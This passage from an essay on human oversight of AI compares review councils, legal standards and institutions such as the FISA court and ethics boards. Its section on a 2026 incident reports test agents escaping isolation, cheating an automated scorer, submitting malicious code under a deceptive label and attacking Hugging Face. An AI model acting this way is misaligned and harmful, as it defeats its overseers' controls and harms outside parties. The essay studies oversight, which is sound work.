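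This changes what a weak council should be compared with. The lax council described earlier approves 45 of every 50 unsound plans. It does a little good compared with running the same AI system unsupervised, because it stops the other five. But if the hospital's board would never have let a machine rank patients unsupervised, and agreed only because a council would check each plan, then the council has allowed 45 unsound plans per 1,000 that would not otherwise have existed. Whether patients are worse off depends on how many bad decisions the hospital's old procedure produced, which the board may never have counted.

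Green has stronger evidence for one half of his argument than for the other. Many experiments bear on whether people can oversee automated advice. His claim that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt bad systems is an inference from how the rules work, since a survey of policy texts cannot show how many systems agencies would have rejected without the rules.

Later writers have mostly refined the diagnosis. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, summarises two of them. Crootof and colleagues (2023) pointed out that institutions put people into automated processes for different purposes, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, providing someone to hold accountable and slowing things down. Laux (2024) shifted attention from the individual reviewer to the institution, whose incentives and capacity determine whether oversight is substantive or ceremonial. A hospital should therefore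 decide what its council is for. If the purpose is to give families someone to talk to, seven kind and patient people may do it well even if they catch none of the system's errors.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relations among people, such as between reviewers and the people affected. She worries that a confident machine output makes professionals less likely to ask a colleague. This is an opinion piece with no measurements, but the worry applies to the intensive-care plan. The doctor who would once have rung the rural hospital about its patients may not call after seeing a complete ranking on the screen.

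Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the result "fictional human oversight", in which an organisation keeps its reviewers but does not preserve their time, evidence or authority. They also describe "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance its record justifies. They present the paper as a synthesis of other research with no new data, and its graph of growing reliance is illustrative.

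The court reviewers described earlier, however, caught most of the AI assistant's wrong recommendations when they used it to check default judgments against a list of requirements. Green's conclusion is too strong for reviewers who have a case file, a list of requirements and a question with a definite answer, though it remains plausible for a council that has to judge a whole plan in an afternoon.

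### The reviewer who takes the blame

A person may have to answer for a system they cannot really control. SmarterArticles quotes two researchers who named this problem in 2019. Ben Wagner called the use of people as rubber stamps in an otherwise automated process "quasi-automation", and warned that laws about purely automated decisions may not apply to it. Madeleine Clare Elish compared the person to a car's crumple zone, which buckles in a crash to protect the passengers. In her "moral crumple zone", a human operator "bears the brunt" of responsibility when the system fails, while the technology appears sound.

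Suppose the bed plan leaves out the rural hospital and several of its patients die. The hospital's lawyers produce minutes showing that seven named council members approved the plan. The developer says it only supplied a recommendation and the council made the decision. The minutes name only the members, who had four hours to review the plan and no way of knowing that the training records lacked that hospital.

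In the cases above, though, the legal claims were against the companies. The Amsterdam court ruled against Uber, not the two people in Kraków, and Cigna's patients sued Cigna. Article 22 and the EU's AI Act both put their main duties on organisations. So these cases offer little support for the fear that reviewers will take the legal blame. Doctors on a council could still reasonably worry about blame in the newspapers, at work or from a professional body.

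The expectation of blame can also push members towards approval. A member who refuses a plan that would have worked has made a visible, personal mistake, whereas the approval of a bad plan can be partly attributed to six colleagues and the AI system. Removing all responsibility from members would not help, because they would have less reason to read carefully. It seems fairer to hold them responsible for what they could have done, such as opening the file and asking whether any group of patients was missing, and to hold the developer and the hospital responsible for the training data.

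### What the legal tests ask

Several legislatures, a court and a parliamentary committee have tried to separate real review from the token kind.

| Source | Operative words | Force |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Binding since 2018 |
| EU Court of Justice, SCHUFA (2023) | a lender "draws strongly" on a score | Binding interpretation of Article 22 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | overseers can "disregard, override or reverse the output" | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
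| California, SB 947 | an employer "primarily relies" on a system | From July 2027 |
| UK Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) | the "mere presence" of a human "is not enough" | Recommendation |

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that a bank could therefore argue that the article does not apply when an employee refuses a loan on an algorithm's recommendation. European data protection authorities have tried to close this loophole in their guidance. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Uber rulings, the guidance requires intervention by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

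The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had reported that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) interprets the judgment as applying even if the person at the bank has formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. The court looked at how the whole process worked and gave little weight to who had signed at the end.

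The test is a sensible way to catch a rubber stamp, but it measures the system's influence, and a good adviser also has a lot of influence. The careful and lax councils described earlier both "draw strongly" on a system that is right 95% of the time, as they should, so the test would treat them alike. It is also unsettled how far the SCHUFA reasoning, which concerned one company producing scores for another, applies to a single hospital that runs its own system.

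Passing the test can weaken a patient's right to an explanation of the algorithm's logic, because the Amsterdam court tied that right to fully automated decisions. On the court's reading, the better the council's review, the weaker the daughter's claim under the GDPR to learn why the system ranked her father where it did. Metikoš objects that people need an explanation just as much when an algorithm played a crucial part and a person made the final decision, and he prefers the wider view that Austria's data protection authority took in 2020. Article 86 of the final AI Act partly addresses the problem by giving people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision.

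Article 14 of the same act applies earlier, when the system is designed. Developers of high-risk systems must build them so that overseers can understand their capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority". The act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, so the bed plan would probably count as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports the delay to the two dates in the table. The December date applies to listed uses such as triage, and the August date to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

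The duty on automation bias is new. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that Article 22 has so far overlooked the problem. The duty is also modest, because it concerns awareness, which a training course can provide and an inspector can check. But in the trolley experiment, knowing that the advice came from ChatGPT made little difference.

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, is narrower and in one respect stricter. It covers discipline and dismissal at work. According to SmarterArticles, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system for these decisions must have a person corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The output is therefore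 rejected by default, as a claim is in the question-and-answer procedure of Zhang and colleagues. The penalties are small, at up to $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue. A reviewer might also check a productivity score against a personnel file that consists of earlier scores from the same system, which would not be independent corroboration.

In Britain, the safeguards in the Data (Use and Access) Act apply to decisions that lack "meaningful human involvement". *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) shows how vague this phrase is by comparing two designs. In one, the software warns the reviewer whenever a prediction is uncertain. In the other, it withholds uncertain predictions, so that people decide those cases unaided, and passes on the rest without a warning. The second design gives people real decisions to make, but they may rubber-stamp every confident prediction. It is unclear whether either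 design satisfies the act.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the phrase in its report of 14 September 2026. According to Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, the committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's recommendations are not binding, but its standard of independence is the most demanding of the five.

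### Applying the tests to the intensive-care council

Competence is fairly easy to arrange. An intensive-care doctor, a statistician and someone who knows the district would together cover most of the 190 facts and forecasts. Their qualifications would be on file, which is more than Uber was able to show.

Giving the council enough time is harder. Seven members with four hours each have 28 hours in total. A full check takes 33 hours, so they would fall short even if they divided up the premises and never spoke to each other. A court would presumably consider 1.2 seconds too short, but neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a minimum time, so it would have to decide afterwards whether an afternoon was enough.

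To meet the committee's standard of independence, members would have to form a view before seeing the system's ranking. Nobody can rank 65 patients from scratch in an afternoon, but each member could first judge a few difficult pairs of patients and then compare those judgments with the plan.

Authority in these tests means the power to change the result, which the council's veto formally provides, as the agreement of both reviewers did at Uber. Contact with the person affected persuaded the Amsterdam court in the fourth driver's case. By analogy, the council should hear the daughter, or someone who speaks for patients already in a bed, before the hospital moves her father. She can't assess the forecasts, but she may know that he walked to the bathroom this morning.

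The hospital would also need records, because Uber lost when it lacked them. *Unequal Uncertainty* recommends logging how uncertain the model was, whether it gave a warning, and whether the person agreed and why. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that reviewers write the justification in their own words. That makes it harder to approve a plan without reading it, although a fluent member can paraphrase a summary as easily as copy it.

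### A reviewer who has everything and still cannot follow

Suppose the council has all of this, with expert, rested and independent members, a week to decide, and a hospital that will obey a refusal. Its members still can't hold in mind how 200 premises produce one ranking, or follow the forty-page argument for a value weight. None of the five tests directly addresses a council in this position.

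Article 14's wording comes closest, since it requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. Read strictly, this would bar a system whose recommendations its overseers can never understand. But the article requires them to understand the system's capacities and limits only "as appropriate and proportionate". A council could know that the survival model is reliable for adults and poor for children, and know how to switch it off, but still be unable to tell whether this week's plan is sound.

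A court might conclude that a council which cannot follow the plan merely adopts it, which would make the decision automated under Article 22. The hospital would then need one of the article's exceptions. The rules are stricter for health data, where it would need either explicit consent, which an unconscious patient cannot give, or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The usual safeguard for a permitted automated decision is a right to human intervention, but here another person would face the same 200 premises and have the same difficulty following them.

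When a reviewer fails to verify an output, SB 947 has the clearest rule, which bars anyone from using it. Extending that rule to hospitals would protect patients from plans that nobody could check, but it would also give up whatever the system knows that its reviewers don't. It is also unclear what could corroborate the weight a system gives to a value, since there is no record to check it against. The committee's standard has a similar problem, because members who cannot follow the analysis can reach an independent view only of the parts they understand.

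All five tests concern the conditions of review or the influence of the machine. If the reporting is right, Cigna's batches would have failed them, because the conditions were plainly missing. Where the conditions are good but the plan is too hard for the council to judge, the useful evidence is how the council performs on plans with known flaws. Green similarly proposes that agencies produce evidence that a form of human oversight works before they rely on it, but none of the five tests expressly requires this. A hospital could appoint an expert, independent council with a full veto, satisfy an inspector on every point, and never learn that the council catches only one unsound plan in ten.

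## Committees and auditors that review people who know more

Judges, ethics committees and auditors often have to review people who know more than they do. A judge who approves a wiretap hasn't met the informants, and a research ethics committee rarely understands a new drug as well as the scientists who want to test it. Decades of records from some of these bodies show how their review works and where it has failed.

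### A court that almost never refuses

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether federal agencies may use wiretaps and searches to gather foreign intelligence. Its eleven judges come from the ordinary federal courts, and they usually hear only from the government. Clarke reports in a 2014 essay, *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, that agencies made 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012 and the judges refused eleven.

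An approval rate is ambiguous evidence in any case, and this one also leaves out what happens before the government files its final request. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the procedure in a letter to the Senate:

1. The government sends a proposed application, normally at least seven days before it wants a ruling.
2. A lawyer on the court's staff checks it against the law, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge.
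3. The judge forms a preliminary view, and the staff lawyer passes it on to the government.
4. The government adds information, changes the request, asks for a hearing or drops the matter.
5. The judge rules on the final version, and may shorten the surveillance or require extra reports.

The government therefore usually knows what the judge thinks before it files the final application, which is the version counted in the older statistics. The Justice Department (2026) reports that in 2025 it filed 250 final applications involving electronic surveillance. The judges approved all 250 and modified eight, or about 3%. The department also cites a count by the federal courts' administrative office that starts from proposed applications. Of 257 proposals, the judges granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. By this count, the government did not get exactly what it first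 asked for in 39% of cases.

There was a similar contrast in 2013. The Justice Department counted 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance and no refusals, and according to Lawfare the judges modified 34. But Walton found that 24.4% of the matters submitted that summer had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. He cautioned that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a judgement call.

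Clarke explains why a reviewer who never refuses may still have influence. Applications take time and put the applicant's reputation at risk, and government lawyers who have filed thousands of them know what the judges will accept. Suppose agencies want to make 100 wiretap requests, 20 of which are too weak for a strict judge. If they know this, they file only the other 80, and the judge approves them all. A judge who approves everything would receive and approve all 100. Both judges have a perfect approval rate, but the strict one has prevented 20 wiretaps.

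An outsider needs to know what the agencies dropped or changed before filing to tell the two judges apart. The courts' count provides some of this information, but it can't include requests that nobody drafted. It also doesn't show whether the judges changed the right applications. Clarke notes that judges approved 99.93% of ordinary criminal wiretap requests between 1968 and 2012, and he accepts that critics could call that process a rubber stamp too.

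The Washington Times (2018) reported that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court denied a record 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, compared with 21 in the previous four decades or so. Part of this apparent jump is probably due to a change in counting method. The 2017 figures came from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, which Congress first required in 2015, while most of the earlier figures must have come from the count of final applications.

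### Facts that the judges could not check

According to the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG), the judges rely on the application process to give them complete and accurate facts. They can expose a weak argument by asking questions, but they are less likely to catch a false statement that fits the argument. In 2001, after the judges complained about inaccuracies, the FBI adopted the Woods Procedures, which require agents to keep documents supporting the facts in each application.

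In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved all four. WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications* reports 17 significant errors or omissions in them. Seven were in the first application, and according to Lawfare, the government repeated those seven in all three renewals.

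The inspector general then looked at 29 other applications that the court had approved between 2015 and 2019, and found that the FBI had broken the Woods Procedures in all of them. The Hill's *Report finds 'significant lapse' in FBI's management of surveillance warrants* gives a total of 209 errors and reports that 183 supporting files were missing or incomplete among the thousands of applications from 2015 to 2020. Because a statement can be true even if nobody kept the document that proves it, a Lawfare article is right to caution that the audit showed only a risk that the FBI had misled the judges on important matters.

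The inspectors found these problems because they opened the FBI's files, whereas the judges had read applications based on those files. A hospital council that questions an AI system for a week about its 200 premises would be in the judges' position unless somebody also checked the records on the ward.

### Research ethics committees

Most federally funded research on people in the United States needs approval from a research ethics committee, called an institutional review board. Each board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. These boards are probably the closest existing equivalent of a validating council, since a mixed group must approve a proposal from people who know more about it.

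Studies of these boards have mostly measured whether they agree with each other. Lee Green, Julie Lowery and colleagues submitted one study, which only observed care and didn't test any treatment, to the boards of 43 clinics for military veterans. They reported the results in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). One board exempted the study from review, although it didn't qualify for an exemption. Ten boards gave it a quick review, 31 gave it a full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

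Local conditions justify some differences between boards. A clinic with many patients who can't read, for example, may need a different consent procedure. But local conditions are unlikely to explain why one board exempted an observational study and another judged the same study too dangerous.

If boards applying the same standard disagree, some of them are making mistakes, but they can also agree and be wrong. If every board reached the right verdict 90% of the time and their errors were independent, any two would disagree on 18% of proposals, whereas boards that all overlooked the same risk would agree perfectly. Giving boards proposals with known flaws is a better test than comparing their verdicts. For *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982), Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent three flawed proposals to boards at major universities and found that the boards applied their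 standards very inconsistently.

Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed the American research on research ethics boards in 2011. They found many studies of how the boards work and how much they vary, but none that measured how well they protect people. These boards are the committees most like a validating council, and after decades of mandatory review nobody knew how often they caught problems.

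### Judges who review an agency's reasons

Federal judges also review decisions by expert agencies on matters such as air pollution and nuclear safety. In a 1976 case about lead in petrol, two judges on the appeals court in Washington disagreed about how to do this. David Bazelon thought that judges without technical training should make sure the agency used a procedure likely to produce a reasoned decision, rather than try to assess the science themselves. Harold Leventhal thought they had to learn enough of the science to see whether the agency's reasoning made sense. Two years later, the Supreme Court limited Bazelon's approach by stopping judges from imposing procedures on agencies that the law didn't require. Judges now mostly examine the agency's reasons, and ask whether it considered the important factors and whether its evidence supports its conclusion.

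The 1983 case *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* shows what this can achieve. The federal road safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It then dropped the rule because it expected carmakers to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court pointed out that the agency had not considered keeping the rule for airbags alone. The judges didn't need to know how many lives airbags would save to notice that the agency had ignored an obvious option. A council could similarly find that the bed plan left out the rural hospital.

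Judges also hold an agency to the reasons it gave at the time, and do not accept a better explanation its lawyers think of later. This matters for a council reviewing a language model, which can produce a plausible justification for any ranking after the fact.

When judges reject an agency's reasons, they usually send the decision back, and the agency may then reach the same result with a better explanation. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, in *To the Chevron Station* (1990), found that challengers obtained major changes in about 40% of the cases that judges sent back. Reviewing reasons therefore often affects the outcome, though in most cases it may mainly lengthen the agency's written explanation.

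Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear law means, but they still give agencies a lot of room on technical predictions. A similar division would suit a council, which would give the AI system room on forecasts but decide for itself how much weight each value gets. It would not suit cases where value choices are hidden inside the forecasts.

### Ethics bodies inside and outside AI companies

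Several technology companies have set up groups to review their own decisions. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, a paper from April 2023, identify five choices that a company has to make:

- what the board is responsible for
- whether it is part of the company or a separate legal body
- who sits on it
- how it decides, and whether its decisions are binding
- what resources it has

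The second choice, between an internal and an external board, is a tradeoff between information and independence. Employees on an internal board can learn what is going on from their colleagues, but senior managers can disband the board whenever they like. An external board is harder to control, but it takes longer to get information and may never understand how the company really works.

| Body | Members | Powers | Access | Record |
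|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | 8 | Advice | Four meetings a year planned | Closed in 2019, a week after Google announced it |
| Microsoft's AETHER Committee | 20 | Advice to the company's leaders | Internal; engineers join its working groups | Active in April 2023 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | Can overrule decisions about posts | Depends on what Meta discloses | Still deciding cases in 2025 |
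| Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board | 11 | Advice | Two formal meetings a year, with other contact between them | Nine members resigned in 2022 |

Schuett and colleagues collected the membership figures. Google's council failed because of its choice of members, two of whom were so controversial that employees petitioned to remove them. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced Taser-equipped drones for schools without first consulting its ethics board. The nine members who resigned could embarrass the company, but they had no way to stop the plan. Axon later set up a new advisory council with a narrower task.

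Schuett and colleagues found that only Meta's board could make binding decisions. Meta pays for the board through a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the members. Its binding decisions cover individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, while its recommendations on general policy are only advisory. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful content and ended its American fact-checking programme. The board wrote in April 2025 that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure.

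In 2021, its first full year, the board decided 20 cases from more than a million appeals and overturned Meta's decision in 14 of them. The board chooses difficult and important cases, so this 70% rate doesn't show how often Meta is wrong in general. The surveillance court's figures have the opposite bias, because the government chooses which final applications to file.

The board has had more trouble getting information from Meta than understanding it. Its members can read a disputed post as well as anyone at the company. But in October 2021 they complained that Meta had not been "fully forthcoming" about a system that gave well-known users special treatment. Meta had said little about this system when the board reviewed Meta's suspension of Donald Trump, and leaked documents revealed its full extent.

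Schuett and colleagues also warn that an ethics board can make a company less careful. Other teams may check less for risks if they assume the board is doing it. A board that meets twice a year would then do less checking than those teams had stopped doing.

### What an auditor of an AI developer should look for

An article on the legal website Mondaq separates three things that companies call a "control". The first is a statement of what should happen, such as a rule that people will review AI outputs. The second is the mechanism that makes it happen, including the reviewer's time, information and power to refuse. The third is evidence that the mechanism operated. Auditors have long examined a control's design, implementation and effectiveness separately.

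OpenAI's attempt to keep its AI agents apart in July 2026 shows why all three matter. The company was testing agents on hacking tasks and intended each to work in isolation, but all of them installed software through one shared package repository. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, worked on a vulnerability that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July. It approved a restart the next day. By the following afternoon some agents were exchanging messages again.

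The main message board used directory names in the repository, which an agent could write with just the permissions it needed to install software. OpenAI required the agents to be isolated and had responded to a known weakness, but the isolation failed. Before restarting, OpenAI could have tested the isolation by asking two agents to try to leave each other a message.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models then got internet access and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased OpenAI research model was the main cause.

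### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat.

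The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A transcript of two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, and a person would need roughly 100 hours to read it. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours between them, which is not enough to read two such transcripts.

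METR therefore had AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators checked samples by hand, but the analysis ran to more than a thousand pages and was often hard to follow. They wrote that they had to defer to the AI agents "to a substantial extent in practice".

They caught several mistakes. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, the new reviewer suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. METR saw no sign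 that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

METR had also described what a thorough investigation of this kind would require, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. OpenAI granted part of it:

| What a thorough investigation needs | What METR had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
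| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small amount of activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The scope was narrow in other ways too. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the incident, which left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI and METR published their findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

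More time and data improved the investigation. On the first two visits METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third it received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then learned that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a project stage, was the name of an agent. They also tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and from this estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages.

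OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR was allowed to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text acknowledging it, and said that OpenAI had not. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its wording, but it stands by its conclusions.

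A comment on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. The criticism is fair, but the review was not a formality, because METR's findings were unfavourable to OpenAI's safeguards and models. Unlike a council, METR reviewed events that had already happened and had no power to stop the next test.

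### Promised evaluators and auditors

AI companies have since promised more regular access. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Evaluators who stay for months could learn how a company works and notice problems before they become incidents. They could also come to depend on the company's goodwill more than METR did during its six days.

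On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with Donald Trump. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could ignore its auditor's findings without breaking the law.

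California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, is binding but requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use outside assessors. As signed, the act did not require them to commission an independent audit to test whether their stated controls work, according to Mondaq.

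### Where the comparison with AI fails

The people these institutions review know more than their reviewers, but their mental capacity is similar. An FBI agent and a judge, for example, can keep about the same number of facts in mind. Given enough time, inspectors with ordinary abilities could find the errors in 29 wiretap applications by checking the files behind them. METR's investigators, however, couldn't have read their transcripts no matter how hard they worked, and they used help from the same kind of system they were investigating.

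Human experts also risk their careers and liberty if they mislead a reviewer. In 2020 an FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to altering an email that the bureau had used in preparing an application to continue the Page wiretap. An AI system has no career or liberty to lose. Courts and regulators can punish the company that built it, which may make the company test the system more carefully, but that threat doesn't influence each recommendation the way it influences an official who signs an application.

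Clarke's explanation for the surveillance court depends on a similar difference. Government lawyers hold back weak requests partly because a failed one wastes weeks of work and damages their credibility. An AI system can write a new plan in minutes. Suppose a hospital submitted three slightly different versions of an unsound plan to the careful council described earlier, which approves 30% of such plans. If the reviews were independent, the council would have a 66% chance of approving at least one version. The surveillance court reduces this risk by keeping its staff's analysis and the judge's notes, so whoever handles a renewal can see earlier problems.

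Rivals and insiders have exposed many of the failures that official reviewers missed or could not pursue alone. Insurance companies, which had their own knowledge of car accidents, brought the case about airbags. A former employee leaked the documents about Meta's special treatment of well-known users. An AI system's closest rivals are other AI systems, which may share its training data and mistakes, and its earlier versions do not give information to journalists as former employees can.

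An AI system is easier to review than a person in one respect. A hospital can have it rank the same 65 patients a hundred times, changing one fact each time, to see which facts affect the ranking. A judge cannot do this with an FBI agent, because the agent would remember the question and that would affect the second answer. But reviewers need to be able to run the system themselves. METR could not run the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

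## How a council could be designed and tested

A hospital that can run the AI system itself could combine most of the safeguards discussed so far into one procedure, though it would be largely untested. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that few tested whether human oversight stops harmful outputs. The times and error rates in the example below are therefore assumptions.

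The hospital first has to choose suitable members. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things an overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which a tired or drunk person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. A hospital can easily damage that motivation, for instance by praising members for the number of plans they review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm someone's career when performance is measured this way.

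### Reviewing the intensive-care plan in one afternoon

Seven members have four hours each to review the plan for 40 beds and 65 patients.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Minutes per member |
|---|---|---|
| Judge five pairs of patients before seeing the ranking | Members adopt the system's view without noticing | 30 |
| Read the main premises, the value weights and a list of what would change the ranking | Missing information and hidden value choices | 30 |
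| Examine all ten value weights | A weight the members would reject if they understood it | 100 |
| Read a rival system's objections and check them | Flaws and omissions nobody thought to look for | 40 |
| Check 20 random facts and forecasts, divided among the members | Errors that neither system mentioned | 30 |
| Vote in writing, before any discussion | Members who are right but outnumbered give way | 10 |
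| Treat anything short of approval as a refusal | A tired or deadlocked council lets a plan through | 0 |
| Approve for seven days only, then compare outcomes with forecasts | An error continues unnoticed | A new review each week |

The pairs should include patients who already have a bed and patients ranked near 40th, where a small change decides who gets one. People who record a judgement before seeing advice are still influenced by it, as the laptop experiments showed, but the record shows where they changed their minds.

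The hospital should test the system's list of what would change the ranking. Suppose the system reports that giving credit to patients already in a bed would affect three of the 40 beds. A statistician makes that change and reruns the ranking. If nine beds go to different patients, the system's explanation is wrong, and the council can send the plan back without knowing what caused the error. The ten value weights should also be on the first page. Gaube and colleagues note that poor presentation and too little time can cause overseers to miss what matters.

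Members have to check the rival system's objections, because some will be false and accepting them would block sound plans.

The random sample can also cause wrongful refusals. In the earlier example, the council refused a third of the plans whose premises were all true. Requiring a second member to confirm each failed check cuts this to under 1%, if the two members' mistakes are independent, but it also makes the council less likely to catch false premises. If ten of the 200 premises are false and each member recognises 70% of the false ones they examine, the chance that 20 checks expose at least one of them falls from 51% to 39%.

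Refusal by default is only as safe as the fallback, so the doctors have to keep practising it. The council can reduce harm from wrongful refusals by sending a plan back with a specific objection. Each revised plan needs a new review, and the hospital should limit how many times a plan can be resubmitted.

If approval lasts only seven days, most errors can be corrected, but the death of a patient who lost a bed cannot. The hospital could use the plan to assign empty beds immediately but require separate approval before staff move a patient out of a bed. Some patients would then occupy beds that would help others more.

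These steps use up all four hours, leaving no time for discussion or for hearing from the daughter whose father may lose his bed. The value weights take the most time and don't need to change every week. If the council settled them in advance, each member would have another 100 minutes.

### How many refusals should stop a plan

Councils often decide by majority, but a majority is a poor safeguard when only one or two members are likely to notice a flaw. Suppose each member would refuse 40% of unsound plans and 5% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. If 50 of every 1,000 plans are unsound, the voting rule has a large effect:

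| Refusals needed to stop a plan | Unsound plans stopped (of 50) | Sound plans refused (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 49 | 287 |
| 2 of 7 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 of 7 | 14 | Fewer than 1 |

A majority rule would approve more than two thirds of the unsound plans. Letting any two members stop a plan seems a reasonable compromise here, unless the fallback is so bad that wrongly blocking a sound plan does more harm than carrying out an unsound one. If the members all make the same mistakes, the council stops only 20 of the 50 unsound plans under every rule.

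### Keeping verification for people

Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, proposes a method that bars AI from the final judgement. It has four stages:

1. Researchers use text-analysis software to map what people have written about the problem, and summarise the conflicts of value.
2. A small group of experts chooses a guiding principle, and a language model helps them draft several competing proposals, each a step-by-step procedure.
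3. A committee of different people, working without AI, chooses, amends or rejects the proposals. It records any dissent and writes its own argument for the decision.
4. The institution monitors the results, and must revise or revoke the procedure if they differ from what justified it.

The method distinguishes discovering an option from justifying it. An AI system may suggest a rule for allocating beds, but Rivelli holds that the system's argument for the rule counts as a reason only after a person has assessed it, adopted it and become accountable for it.

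Rivelli says the most serious practical objection is that the committee may merely rubber-stamp the AI's work, and gives three replies. Competing proposals make people ask which is best, rather than whether to accept a single proposal. A step-by-step procedure is easier to criticise than a persuasive essay. Members who must write their own argument cannot simply cite the model.

The replies are sensible, but Rivelli reports no experiment that tests them. If one model drafts three proposals from the same records, all three may leave out the rural hospital. A member can also paraphrase the model's argument instead of writing an original one. Rivelli's claim is mainly about legitimacy, so meeting his criteria would not show that a committee catches unsound plans, just as passing the legal tests would not.

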